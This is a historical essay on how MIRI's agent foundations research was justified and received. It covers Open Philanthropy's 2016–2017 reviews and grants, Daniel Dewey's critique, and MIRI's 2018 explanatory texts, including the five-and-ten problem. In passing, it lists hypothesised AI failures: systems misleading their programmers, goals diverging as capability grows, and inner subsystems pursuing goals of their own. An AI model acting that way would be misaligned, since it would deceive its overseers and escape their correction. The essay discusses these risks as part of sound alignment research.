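In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, so it needed to find out why anyone should expect agent foundations research to help. Unlike most newcomers, it could pay experts, have its staff spend weeks on the question, and talk at length with MIRI's researchers. It also published many of the reviews it received, which makes this the best-documented attempt to work out the motivation before 2018, when MIRI began keeping most of its results private.

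### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months, though Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff. All five were in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. The first was about systems that reason about systems like themselves, and the other four were about logical uncertainty.

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, took the ladder of ever-stronger theories from the tiling research and built a version of it in HOL, a logic used in theorem-proving software.
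- *Inductive Coherence* describes a reasoner whose probabilities come to respect logical relations. The chances it gives to incompatible claims, such as "this digit of pi is a 3" and "this digit is a 5", add up to no more than 1.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* describes a reasoner that learns from frequencies. After seeing enough digits of pi, it considers a 3 and a 5 equally likely at some distant place.
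- *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- Logical induction was still unpublished, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey saw a presentation of logical induction. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and talked many times with MIRI's staff. At the end, the advisors met for a day with Dewey, his colleague Nick Beckstead and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky.

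Only part of this exercise tested whether readers had understood the motivation. Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers about the quality, novelty and difficulty of each paper, and how much it improved understanding of reasoning under limited computation. Only the advisors had to consider AI risk. On their form, Open Philanthropy asked how MIRI thought each paper's questions were related to potential risks from advanced AI.

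### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Some advisors thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well. But there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

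Reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view of MIRI's productivity by comparing the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. The comparison covers five results that MIRI had picked partly to show what its newer staff could do, so it isn't an estimate of MIRI's whole output.

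As a result, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It still gave something because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, brought people into the field, and put a lot of staff time into the review. These reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own judgement, because it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to assess the work, and it was "not confident" that it fully understood MIRI's research.

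Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply than the others and have a better sense of how the research could help. If so, more time with the subject would have made the other advisors more optimistic too. But Christiano had also worked with MIRI on the tiling research, and people rarely collaborate on research they find pointless, so he may have been optimistic about it from the start.

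A renewal after two years would probably require a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of the research, impressive results from a newer MIRI agenda on machine learning, or some other benefit.

### What MIRI predicted

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked Nate Soares to forecast what the reviewers would think. Soares published the forecasts with his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He used three grades, "good", "meh" and "bad". The reviewers gave no grades, but Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of their reviews, covering three of the papers, and it is easy to see roughly which grade each review matches.

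| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviewers | What the external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% good, 65% meh, 25% bad | The only reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project at once. |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% good, 60% meh, 20% bad | One reviewer was not "extremely impressed". The other found the paper clear and apparently correct, but not particularly interesting. |
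| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% good, 57% meh, 35% bad | One reviewer found several problems in the proofs. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. |

Soares predicted the general tone of the reviews correctly, but the HOL paper did much better than he expected, and one criticism of *Asymptotic Convergence* was harsher. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that paper's results incorrect. One reviewer wrote that their validity "cannot be established", though the reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

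Soares had correctly predicted one complaint, that the same paper ignored obvious simplifications. The reviewer who found the problems asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that weights each forecaster by past success. This method can fail if a single coin toss settles the answers to a thousand questions, and the answers arrive only after all thousand forecasts are in. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" gets credit for a thousand correct answers. The standard method then gives that forecaster a large weight on the next toss, when the right probability is still one half. The paper already included a similar example, so Soares had a good answer. But the other external reviewer had read the example and was not convinced that it justified dropping the usual measure of success.

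According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had predicted that its work was unlikely to impress reviewers without far more back-and-forth than there was time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If lukewarm reviews were equally likely in both cases, neither the reviews nor MIRI's correct prediction of them is evidence about whether it had made that progress.

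More usefully, Soares predicted that all the advisors except Christiano would feel they didn't really understand why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. He wrote that he would be very surprised if an advisor claimed to understand both precisely why MIRI thought it important and the result in *Inductive Coherence*, but still said that the result had no bearing on the question.

### How the advisors explained MIRI's reasons

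Four of the published reviews are by advisors, and each of them had to explain why MIRI thought the paper mattered for AI safety.

Commenting on the HOL paper, the first advisor wrote that MIRI expected the most natural approaches to robust reasoning to be "meaningfully analogous to logical reasoning", so obstacles to proofs would also be obstacles to practical systems. Soares replied that this did not quite capture the thinking. He expected that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said MIRI used logic because the tools already existed.

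The second advisor wrote that MIRI imagines an agent that proves theorems about its successors, and hopes to learn something about other kinds of agent by studying it. Soares more or less accepted this description. The advisor still found the work unexciting as safety research, because real agents would probably rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Soares answered that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. Here both sides understood the argument but disagreed about it.

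The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on logical uncertainty, did not answer the question about AI risk. The advisor wrote that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post about it explained the connection, so any answer would take a fair amount of guesswork. The advisor also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood and misjudged the result.

The advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind" and offered some guesses. One was that agents able to modify themselves will eventually fit a good theory of limited reasoning, so it would be safer to build them that way from the start. Soares found this scenario fairly plausible but said it was not high on his list of concerns. His own reason was closer to the advisor's passing remark that systems with a better theoretical basis are likely to be safer.

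Soares then added a reason that the advisor had not guessed. It involves a function that takes an agent's next action as input and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the agent takes that action. The agent has to find an input that gives a high number. It can't compute the function exactly, so it has to make good guesses about the output of a computation it can't finish. This is the problem of the distant digit of pi on a much larger scale. Decision theory is needed to specify the right function, which requires defining "if the agent takes that action". Soares found it worrying that nobody knew, even in principle, how to make these guesses or specify the function properly.

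This explains in a few lines how a digit of pi relates to an agent's choices, and it would have made a good opening for any of the papers. It is less helpful about safety because it doesn't explain how understanding a system's reasoning would help someone direct the system.

### Judging the papers one at a time

Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest way to make a reasoner respect logical relations and the simplest way to make it learn from frequencies. The attempt to combine the two methods led to logical induction. Soares thought of the two papers as one result, but the review process assessed them separately.

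Reviewers and insiders also looked for different things. In comments that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that when one of MIRI's solutions looks hard, MIRI is probably still "flailing around". He expected the ideas that eventually go into a safe AI to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and to seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. The external reviewers had to judge how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. The HOL paper did best by that standard, and it is also the paper that best fits Yudkowsky's description of flailing.

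His view may well be right, but many ideas look obvious afterwards, both important and unimportant, and an outsider who has only the paper cannot tell which kind this one is. Soares similarly wrote that choosing which loose threads to pull on depends on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions is very difficult to pass on. He hoped that a track record of solved problems would eventually let outsiders judge the intuitions by their results.

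In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but called the criticisms reasonable. It said that if the reviewers had missed the papers' importance, either MIRI had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

Soares went further in October 2016, while answering a critic who thought the reviews showed the research to be weak. He said he had badly overestimated how well he was getting his meaning across. When Dewey wrote up his understanding partway through the review, it repeatedly differed from what Soares had meant. Soares had not thought it necessary to have Dewey explain the ideas back to him. The extent of the problem surprised Soares, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had done alignment research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The critic replied that blaming misunderstanding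 after such a thorough review made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

### Dewey's reconstruction

Dewey published his own assessment in the following year. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, reported that he had talked to MIRI's staff many times about why they thought a catastrophe was likely without progress on HRAD, and often had "trouble coming away with crisply articulated reasons". He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case, talking to MIRI and to their advisors as they went. Those versions did not seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and Open Philanthropy's staff found them neither easy to understand nor persuasive. Dewey fell back on a simpler case:

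1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such an account are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to understand reasoning and decision-making deeply first.

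He also described HRAD as a kind of basic science, in which researchers investigate something that confuses them without knowing what use the answer will have. He gave Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as examples of people who did this with great success.

The argument is easy to follow, but it no longer includes the individual problems. Someone who knew only these four steps could explain why MIRI wanted a theory but not why it was studying the digits of pi. Dewey noted that the case doesn't depend on any claim about how particular failures relate to particular HRAD problems. It would support any basic research into how AI systems ought to reason.

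Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI claimed, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. His main doubt was whether HRAD would apply to real systems. He could not find a case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design an AI system. AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, was very close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, but nobody seemed to have been able to apply it. Researchers might in theory be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

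Because of this doubt, and because few AI researchers strongly advocated HRAD, Dewey gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned systems, assuming that the work matured and that little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent to account for other research, mainly Christiano's proposal to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that proposal worked, little would be left for HRAD to do.

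Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD research, partly because a 10 per cent chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe is still worth some money, and partly because few other funders would support it. He also thought it would be a mistake to give a very low probability, such as 1 per cent, to MIRI being closer to the truth than he was.

### Do specific failures guide the work?

Soares replied in the comments under Dewey's post that the second and third steps were "a decent summary" of why MIRI prioritized HRAD, but he wanted to change the third. He claimed that small mistakes early in the design process can produce a system that is extremely difficult to align. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because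 of it. Soares thought a serious flaw would lead to catastrophe less often than to a system that did not work at all, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but had no idea how to fix in time. Dewey said this was particularly helpful to know, although he had been discussing the subject with MIRI for years.

Dewey's version of the case was about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody can foresee. Soares wanted less emphasis on these, since MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that it thought were easy to foresee. But he gave logical uncertainty as an example of a problem that MIRI studied, though not because of any particular failure. This confused Dewey, because the example seemed to him to support what he had believed before reading Soares's comment, that MIRI was not using failures to decide what to work on.

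A further reply from MIRI's side listed some of the failures MIRI expected. A system might pursue extreme solutions or have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Its goal might match the intended one while it was weak but diverge as it became more capable. HRAD was supposed to help with many such failures at once by giving people a better general understanding of AI systems. Each research problem usually had no simple link to a single failure, but MIRI would have had different research priorities if it had expected very different failures.

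These positions are compatible, because the expected failures can be a reason to want general understanding without determining which problem to study next. But the reply left out which problems MIRI would have dropped if it had expected different failures. Without this, a reader cannot tell from the list of failures why MIRI studied logical uncertainty.

Soares had given a clearer answer in 2016, in his comments on the reviews. He wrote that MIRI usually chose its research by imagining trying to design an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome even then. It did not usually work backwards from imagined disasters. That autumn he also acknowledged that he had given Dewey the wrong impression early on. Dewey had asked which specific failure would happen if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had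 tried to answer when he should have explained that MIRI did not usually choose problems that way. Three years after Dewey's post, Issa Rice summarised the debate in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, and found it unclear what the disagreement was about.

### Poor communication or a weak case?

Soares thought MIRI's reasons for the research had not reached the reviewers. Dewey accepted that communication had been difficult but did not think it explained much of the reviewers' lack of interest. He wrote that the reviewers' descriptions of the papers' questions, conclusions and intended relationship to AI risk seemed thoughtful and, as far as he could tell, accurate. He would have expected less accurate and more dismissive reviews if social and communication problems had determined their opinions.

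The published reviews support Dewey on the questions and conclusions. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* explained the problem of logical uncertainty using the 10^100th digit of pi, about as well as MIRI ever has. The reviews support Dewey much less on the relationship to AI risk. Of the four advisors' answers, Soares more or less accepted one and corrected another. The third was blank, and the fourth was a set of guesses that missed Soares's main concern. Dewey had seen more reviews than Open Philanthropy made public, so he may have had better evidence, but the published ones show that the advisors understood the logical uncertainty papers without knowing what MIRI wanted them for.

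Dewey's better argument was that researchers at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had taken up other problems MIRI had proposed, namely how to specify good goals and how to build systems that accept correction. If MIRI's odd style and its position outside universities had kept researchers away from HRAD, they should have kept them away from those problems too. This is good evidence against a general prejudice towards MIRI. It is weaker evidence that people had understood HRAD, because it is easy to see why an AI should let its operators correct it, whereas logical uncertainty needs a long explanation.

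Other people gave similar reports in the comments on Dewey's post. Dewey found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than anything beyond the basic case for HRAD, even though Christiano was the only one making them. Another commenter had spent more time on MIRI's approach than on Christiano's and still understood it less well. A third commenter, who had followed MIRI since 2011, was not convinced at the start by its arguments for specific research directions, and many people had tried to explain them since. One participant, judging only from what was online, thought Christiano's approach might look simple because fewer people had criticised it, since each good objection forces a proposal's defenders to add complications. Christiano agreed that his approach had received less discussion, but thought it was more concrete and therefore easier to criticise.

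Even perfect communication would have left a real disagreement. Soares thought that he and the advisors had similar expectations about whether people would understand how early advanced systems reason. He suspected that they differed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first. He thought these two differences explained most of the gap between MIRI's research priorities and the advisors'.

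Dewey seems at first to treat philosophers and AI researchers inconsistently. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, and he thought few professional philosophers had shown interest in it because of social dynamics and poor communication. But he took AI researchers' low interest in HRAD as evidence against it.

He saw the problem and gave a reason for the difference. His confidence in the decision theory came mainly from conversations with a very small number of philosophers who he knew had seriously evaluated it, and partly from the absence of good objections. HRAD had no comparable endorsement. He considered Open Philanthropy's advisors among the outsiders best qualified to judge it, and on balance they were sceptical.

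Giving more weight to people who have looked closely is sensible, but a very small group of philosophers is weak evidence, especially if those who studied MIRI's work were already sympathetic to it. The same rule would also give extra weight to Christiano, who had looked at HRAD for longer than the other advisors and liked it more. Dewey's reasons justify treating the two cases somewhat differently, but they don't rule out that poor communication had also lost HRAD many potential supporters, particularly since in two of the four published advisor reviews, the advisor could not say with any confidence what the research was for.

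### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous grant and not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's first reason for making a large grant to MIRI was a new, very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Dewey had said that HRAD lacked the kind of endorsement that a few philosophers had given MIRI's decision theory, and the review provided one. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no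 longer look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

The review clearly mattered a lot, but Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant on that basis alone, and it also relied on its existing view of MIRI's judgement, values and history. On balance, its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical about the value of the research, though it had become more confident of the weaker claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The critic who had argued with Soares in 2016 had also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. He conceded the bet, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

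MIRI had always said logical induction was better than the papers that led up to it, and the external reviewers of 2016 had not seen it. The new reviewer may have admired a stronger theorem without understanding any better than the earlier reviewers what it was for. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would probably want a stronger case for the relevance of the research, but its announcement of the new grant described no such case. The announcement also did not name the reviewer or quote the review, so outsiders could not learn why this expert admired logical induction.

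## 2018: MIRI tries to explain the motivation in public

Open Philanthropy's review had shown MIRI that well-prepared readers could understand its papers without learning why it had written them. In the autumn of 2018, MIRI's researchers published three texts that deal with the reasons more directly. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a fictional dialogue. "Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, introduces the research problems. Nate Soares's update on MIRI's research describes what he and his colleagues called deconfusion.

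### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

Yudkowsky's dialogue takes place in a world where people have learned by trial and error to build aircraft and rockets, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works for an institute that studies how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso doubts that anyone needs the institute's mathematics.

The obvious plan, pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon and firing, fails because the Moon moves and gravity bends the rocket's path. The Moon travels about a kilometre a second, so during a three-day flight it covers roughly 260,000 kilometres, or 75 times its own width. Someone has to work out where the rocket and the Moon will both be. Better engines and a stronger hull don't help with that, and nobody in Beth's world has the concepts to do it.

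Beth's colleagues therefore study cannonballs. Their "tiling positions" problem asks how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth and returning to its starting point. In Newtonian mechanics, if there is no air, the ball stays on a circle of radius R when its speed v satisfies v²/R = g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and R at 6,400 kilometres, v is about 7.9 kilometres a second. They study this problem, even though the institute has no use for a cannonball in orbit, because people who can't find that speed without the complications of air and weather have no hope of plotting a route to the Moon.

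The problem's name is a pun on MIRI's tiling agents, and "logical undiscreteness", another of the institute's problems, stands for logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky was answering the complaint that MIRI's imaginary agents look nothing like real AI systems. Beth replies that her simplified problems are useful because her colleagues can't solve even those, which shows that they lack some basic idea that the real problem also requires.

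MIRI had already used the rocket analogy in a 2015 essay, *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also carried. The essay distinguishes "rocket alignment research", the work needed to arrive at the right destination, from the work of reaching escape velocity safely and choosing a landing site. It also discusses a question MIRI often heard: what bad thing happens to a rocket if nobody develops calculus? Does the pilot fail to add up the tiny vectors fast enough during a course correction? MIRI meant the question to sound misguided, since it was not picturing a particular AI system that fails because it mishandles logical uncertainty. One reader replied that the scenario with the pilot sounded entirely plausible.

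A commenter who knew the history of the 2018 dialogue said that the essay was an attempt to rewrite an early draft of the dialogue, and that it did not convey the idea very well. The commenter thought the dialogue did better, at least for readers who already knew its purpose and knew that MIRI was a mathematical research group working on AI safety.

Others did have trouble with it. One commenter expected some readers to miss that Beth's world has no Newtonian physics, get confused and give up. Yudkowsky's opening line was later changed to make this clearer. Another reader spent about five minutes trying to work out what an orbiting cannonball implied about tiling agents, then decided that the connection was only a pun. A third found it frightening that alignment research might be at the stage before calculus, and was told that Yudkowsky mainly wanted to illustrate what kind of problem alignment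 was and that nobody knew how much work was left.

The dialogue explains well why someone might study a simplified problem with no direct application, but it leaves out why the work is urgent. If a rocket misses the Moon, its builders can learn from the failure and launch another, so Alfonso could reasonably propose to learn by launching. MIRI rejects this approach for AI because a sufficiently capable misaligned system might leave nobody able to try again. One commenter rewrote part of the dialogue so that the rocket destroys the Earth if it misses. Another pointed out that people landed on the Moon at the first crewed attempt, so engineers can sometimes get the last and most dangerous step right without having failed at it first.

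The analogy also assumes that a theory of agents will help people direct whatever AI systems they have, even large neural networks that nobody designed in detail. Daniel Dewey had doubted this in 2017. The dialogue doesn't answer his doubt, because Yudkowsky chose a science in which the theory is known to apply. Newton's laws apply to every rocket, including one whose builders know nothing about them.

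The analogy simplified MIRI's view in 2018, because MIRI wanted a new kind of rocket as well as the laws of motion. In the update, Nate Soares wrote that an advanced system built on principles like those of current ones would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress on making such systems robust. Some of MIRI's newer projects aimed to find a different basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand.

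### Deconfusion

Soares's update gives a more general account of what MIRI wanted from its research. He defined deconfusion as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without this concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". The group got excited about logical induction, which had no engineering use, and even worried about whether it was safe to release. With the concept of deconfusion, Salamon saw MIRI as directly approaching what looked like the critical problem.

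Soares's first example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. Though he was not as good a mathematician as they were, he was no longer confused by the age of twenty, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed.

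Cantor compared the sizes of collections by pairing off their members. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7 and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over on either side, so the collection is still the same size. But removing every number from 8 upwards takes away infinitely many numbers and leaves eight, while removing every number also takes away infinitely many and leaves none. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so the child's second question no longer arises, and we can see this without calculating anything.

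The example shows much of what MIRI counts as progress. Someone who has learned Cantor's concepts can stop asking a bad question, and can teach this to people who could never have developed the concepts themselves. The example also explains why a result that sounds obvious might be valuable. But readers already know that better concepts of infinity were available, and the example doesn't help them tell whether the same is true of "agent" or "optimisation", or whether these are just loose words that people can use safely without a theory.

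Soares offered his own difficulties as evidence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, reasons only about a board, and he felt that nobody would need to worry about it taking over the world even if it ran on an enormous computer. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. He then tried to say what "reasoning about the real world" meant. It can't require an accurate description of reality, because ancient people did it with no idea of physics. Perhaps it means having a small internal representation of the whole of reality, but he could not say why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one when a chessboard does not. He suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

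This is probably the most useful passage in the update for a newcomer. Readers can try to answer the question and notice where they get stuck, and they can see that the answer would help to identify which systems are dangerous. The passage links confusion to alignment much better than the example of infinity does. But a sceptic might say that engineers could test whether a system plans beyond its assigned task without first defining "the real world".

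Soares's other main example concerns how ideas spread. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, developed a formal language for it and expressed those intuitions in three lines. Other researchers could then build on them quickly. Soares thought most of MIRI's research at the time was at best like Faraday's notes.

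Soares said something similar about the history of concern about AI. In 1998, even people who later became serious thinkers made confused remarks, such as that the economy was already superintelligent or that people could just unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares believed that scientists had started to take the risk seriously only once its main proponents had become less confused. This is hard to check, because AI systems also improved greatly in the same period, and that alone would have made more scientists pay attention.

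If Soares is right, MIRI's reasons were hard to pass on partly because its researchers did not yet fully understand the subject, so better writing could have fixed only part of the problem. His example also offers some hope to newcomers who have only the written record, because Maxwell learned Faraday's intuitions from Faraday's writing long before anyone had put them in a tidy form. An outsider might do the same with MIRI's work if enough of it were available, but the same update announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private.

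Soares admitted that the full idea of deconfusion was "not trivial to transmit", and assumed that anyone reading a MIRI strategy update probably had part of it already. He referred readers who wanted another explanation to Yudkowsky's dialogue and to Demski and Garrabrant's introduction, or invited them to discuss it in person at a workshop. He warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by its new work either. Much of the account therefore does more to help people who already share MIRI's outlook put it into words than to explain it to anyone else.

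### Embedded Agency

"Embedded Agency" was meant for people who wanted to know what the problems were and how they fitted together. MIRI (2018) called it the "new core introductory resource" for its agent foundations research. In the same newsletter, MIRI recommended Garrabrant's exercises on fixed-point theorems, from which newcomers could learn the mathematics. Garrabrant had found introductory courses in every branch of mathematics more helpful for this research than advanced ones.

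Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and doesn't need to wonder what he is made of. Emmy has to act in the real world, which contains her. Most formal theories of rational agents describe someone in Alexei's position, while any actual agent is in Emmy's. Her situation leads to four groups of problems:

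- Decision theory: Alexei's choice is an input to the game, so he can ask what the game would do with each input. Emmy's choice is an event in the world like any other, and she will make only one choice. It is unclear what she is asking when she asks what would have followed from the others.
- Embedded world-models: Emmy is smaller than the world and can't store a complete description of it, especially since the description would have to include her. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but the true one won't fit in her head. Logical uncertainty belongs here, since she can't work out everything that follows from the hypotheses she does have.
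- Robust delegation: Emmy can learn, change herself or build helpers, and wants the resulting smarter agents to keep pursuing her goals. This includes the Löbian obstacle, and also the position of people who build an AI that is more capable than they are.
- Subsystem alignment: Emmy consists of parts, and some of them may end up working against her. If she searches for a mechanism that solves problems well, she may find one that has goals of its own. Soares gave evolution as an example in his update: it selected people for passing on their genes, and they invented birth control.

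The 2014 agenda had listed logical uncertainty as a separate topic, and none of its core topics corresponded to subsystem alignment. The new arrangement makes it easier to see why the same people worked on all these problems, since each arises because an agent is part of its world.

### The five-and-ten problem

One puzzle in the decision theory part shows how badly a reasonable-looking agent can do. The agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the game, and it searches for proofs about what it will get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

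It seems the agent must take the $10, because no sound proof could show that $5 is more than $10. But consider the statement S: "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. According to S the $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes it.
2. The agent then gets $5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if… then…" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The second half of S is therefore also true.
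4. So if the agent finds a proof of S, then S is true. This argument uses only the agent's program and the rules of the game, so the agent's formal theory can prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 5 is stated for proofs of any length, but a version of the theorem for limited-length proofs covers an agent that eventually stops searching, as long as the limit is high enough.

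Nothing in the derivation is false. The agent's theory is consistent, the agent reasons correctly, and S is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. For the same reason, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are also true. The agent went wrong by treating one of these statements as information about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

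Statements about what would have happened are called counterfactuals. People can easily see here that the agent would have got $10, but the puzzle is meant to show that nobody has a general rule for identifying the right counterfactuals when an agent can prove things about its own choice. Alexei doesn't need such a rule because the game accepts any input and he can leave his own program out of the calculation, whereas Emmy's program is part of what she is reasoning about.

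Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is

P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, which is undefined. A designer could make the agent choose at random one time in a hundred, so that it is never certain. It would then learn that taking the $10 pays better. But a random choice can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that makes its random choices separately, and both normally cooperate. When the agent defects at random, the copy will usually still cooperate, so defecting will appear to give a better result. If the agent then adopts defection as its policy, the copy will do the same, and both will do worse than if they had cooperated.

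Soares wrote in his 2016 replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers that nobody knew how to define "if the agent takes that action". The puzzle fills a gap in those replies by letting a reader work through the six steps and see the missing definition cause a failure in a very simple case.

The reader still hasn't learned why this matters for alignment. A system trained by trial and error would soon learn to take the $10 without proving anything about itself. A sceptic could follow every step and conclude that the problem comes from an odd way of designing agents.

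### Curiosity and usefulness

In their closing part, "Embedded Curiosities", Demski and Garrabrant explained that researchers had usually given AI risk as the reason for working on such problems, and that it still motivated most of the people doing so. In their view, people who build powerful AI systems should be able to understand them and be confident about how they will behave. But the introduction had presented the problems as intellectual puzzles, without trying to go through the long arguments about which conceptual insights this requires.

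Demski and Garrabrant chose this approach partly because talking about usefulness had led to misunderstandings. Readers who expect a problem to be useful tend to look for a direct link between it and a particular way that AI might fail. Demski and Garrabrant worried instead that the basic concepts people use to think about agents break down once the agent is part of the world, and that developers might still be relying on those concepts when they build very powerful systems. They did not expect a future system to cause harm by being too Bayesian, and they certainly did not expect anyone to write one in formal logic. They also doubted that researchers would sort out the concepts while making AI more capable, since evolution had produced human brains without any such understanding.

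They thought curiosity also had a practical benefit. Someone who asks only what will be useful may rely on whatever shaky assumptions are at hand to reach a conclusion, while a curious person is more likely to go back and check them. But they said curiosity was not the ultimate reason for choosing these problems.

This sensibly corrects the misreading behind Dewey's questions about specific failures. It also means that MIRI's main introduction for newcomers deliberately left out most of the case for its research. A reader who finishes it will know why the problems are connected and puzzling, but not why alignment depends on solving them. On that point, the two companion texts offer an analogy and a general account of confusion.

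### An outsider names a premise

In September 2018, before any of these texts appeared, Richard Ngo, an outsider who was sceptical of agent foundations research, tried to describe what MIRI's researchers were taking for granted. He called it "realism about rationality". Issa Rice, in his notes *Something like realism about rationality*, credits Ngo with introducing the phrase, though people had discussed the general idea earlier under other names.

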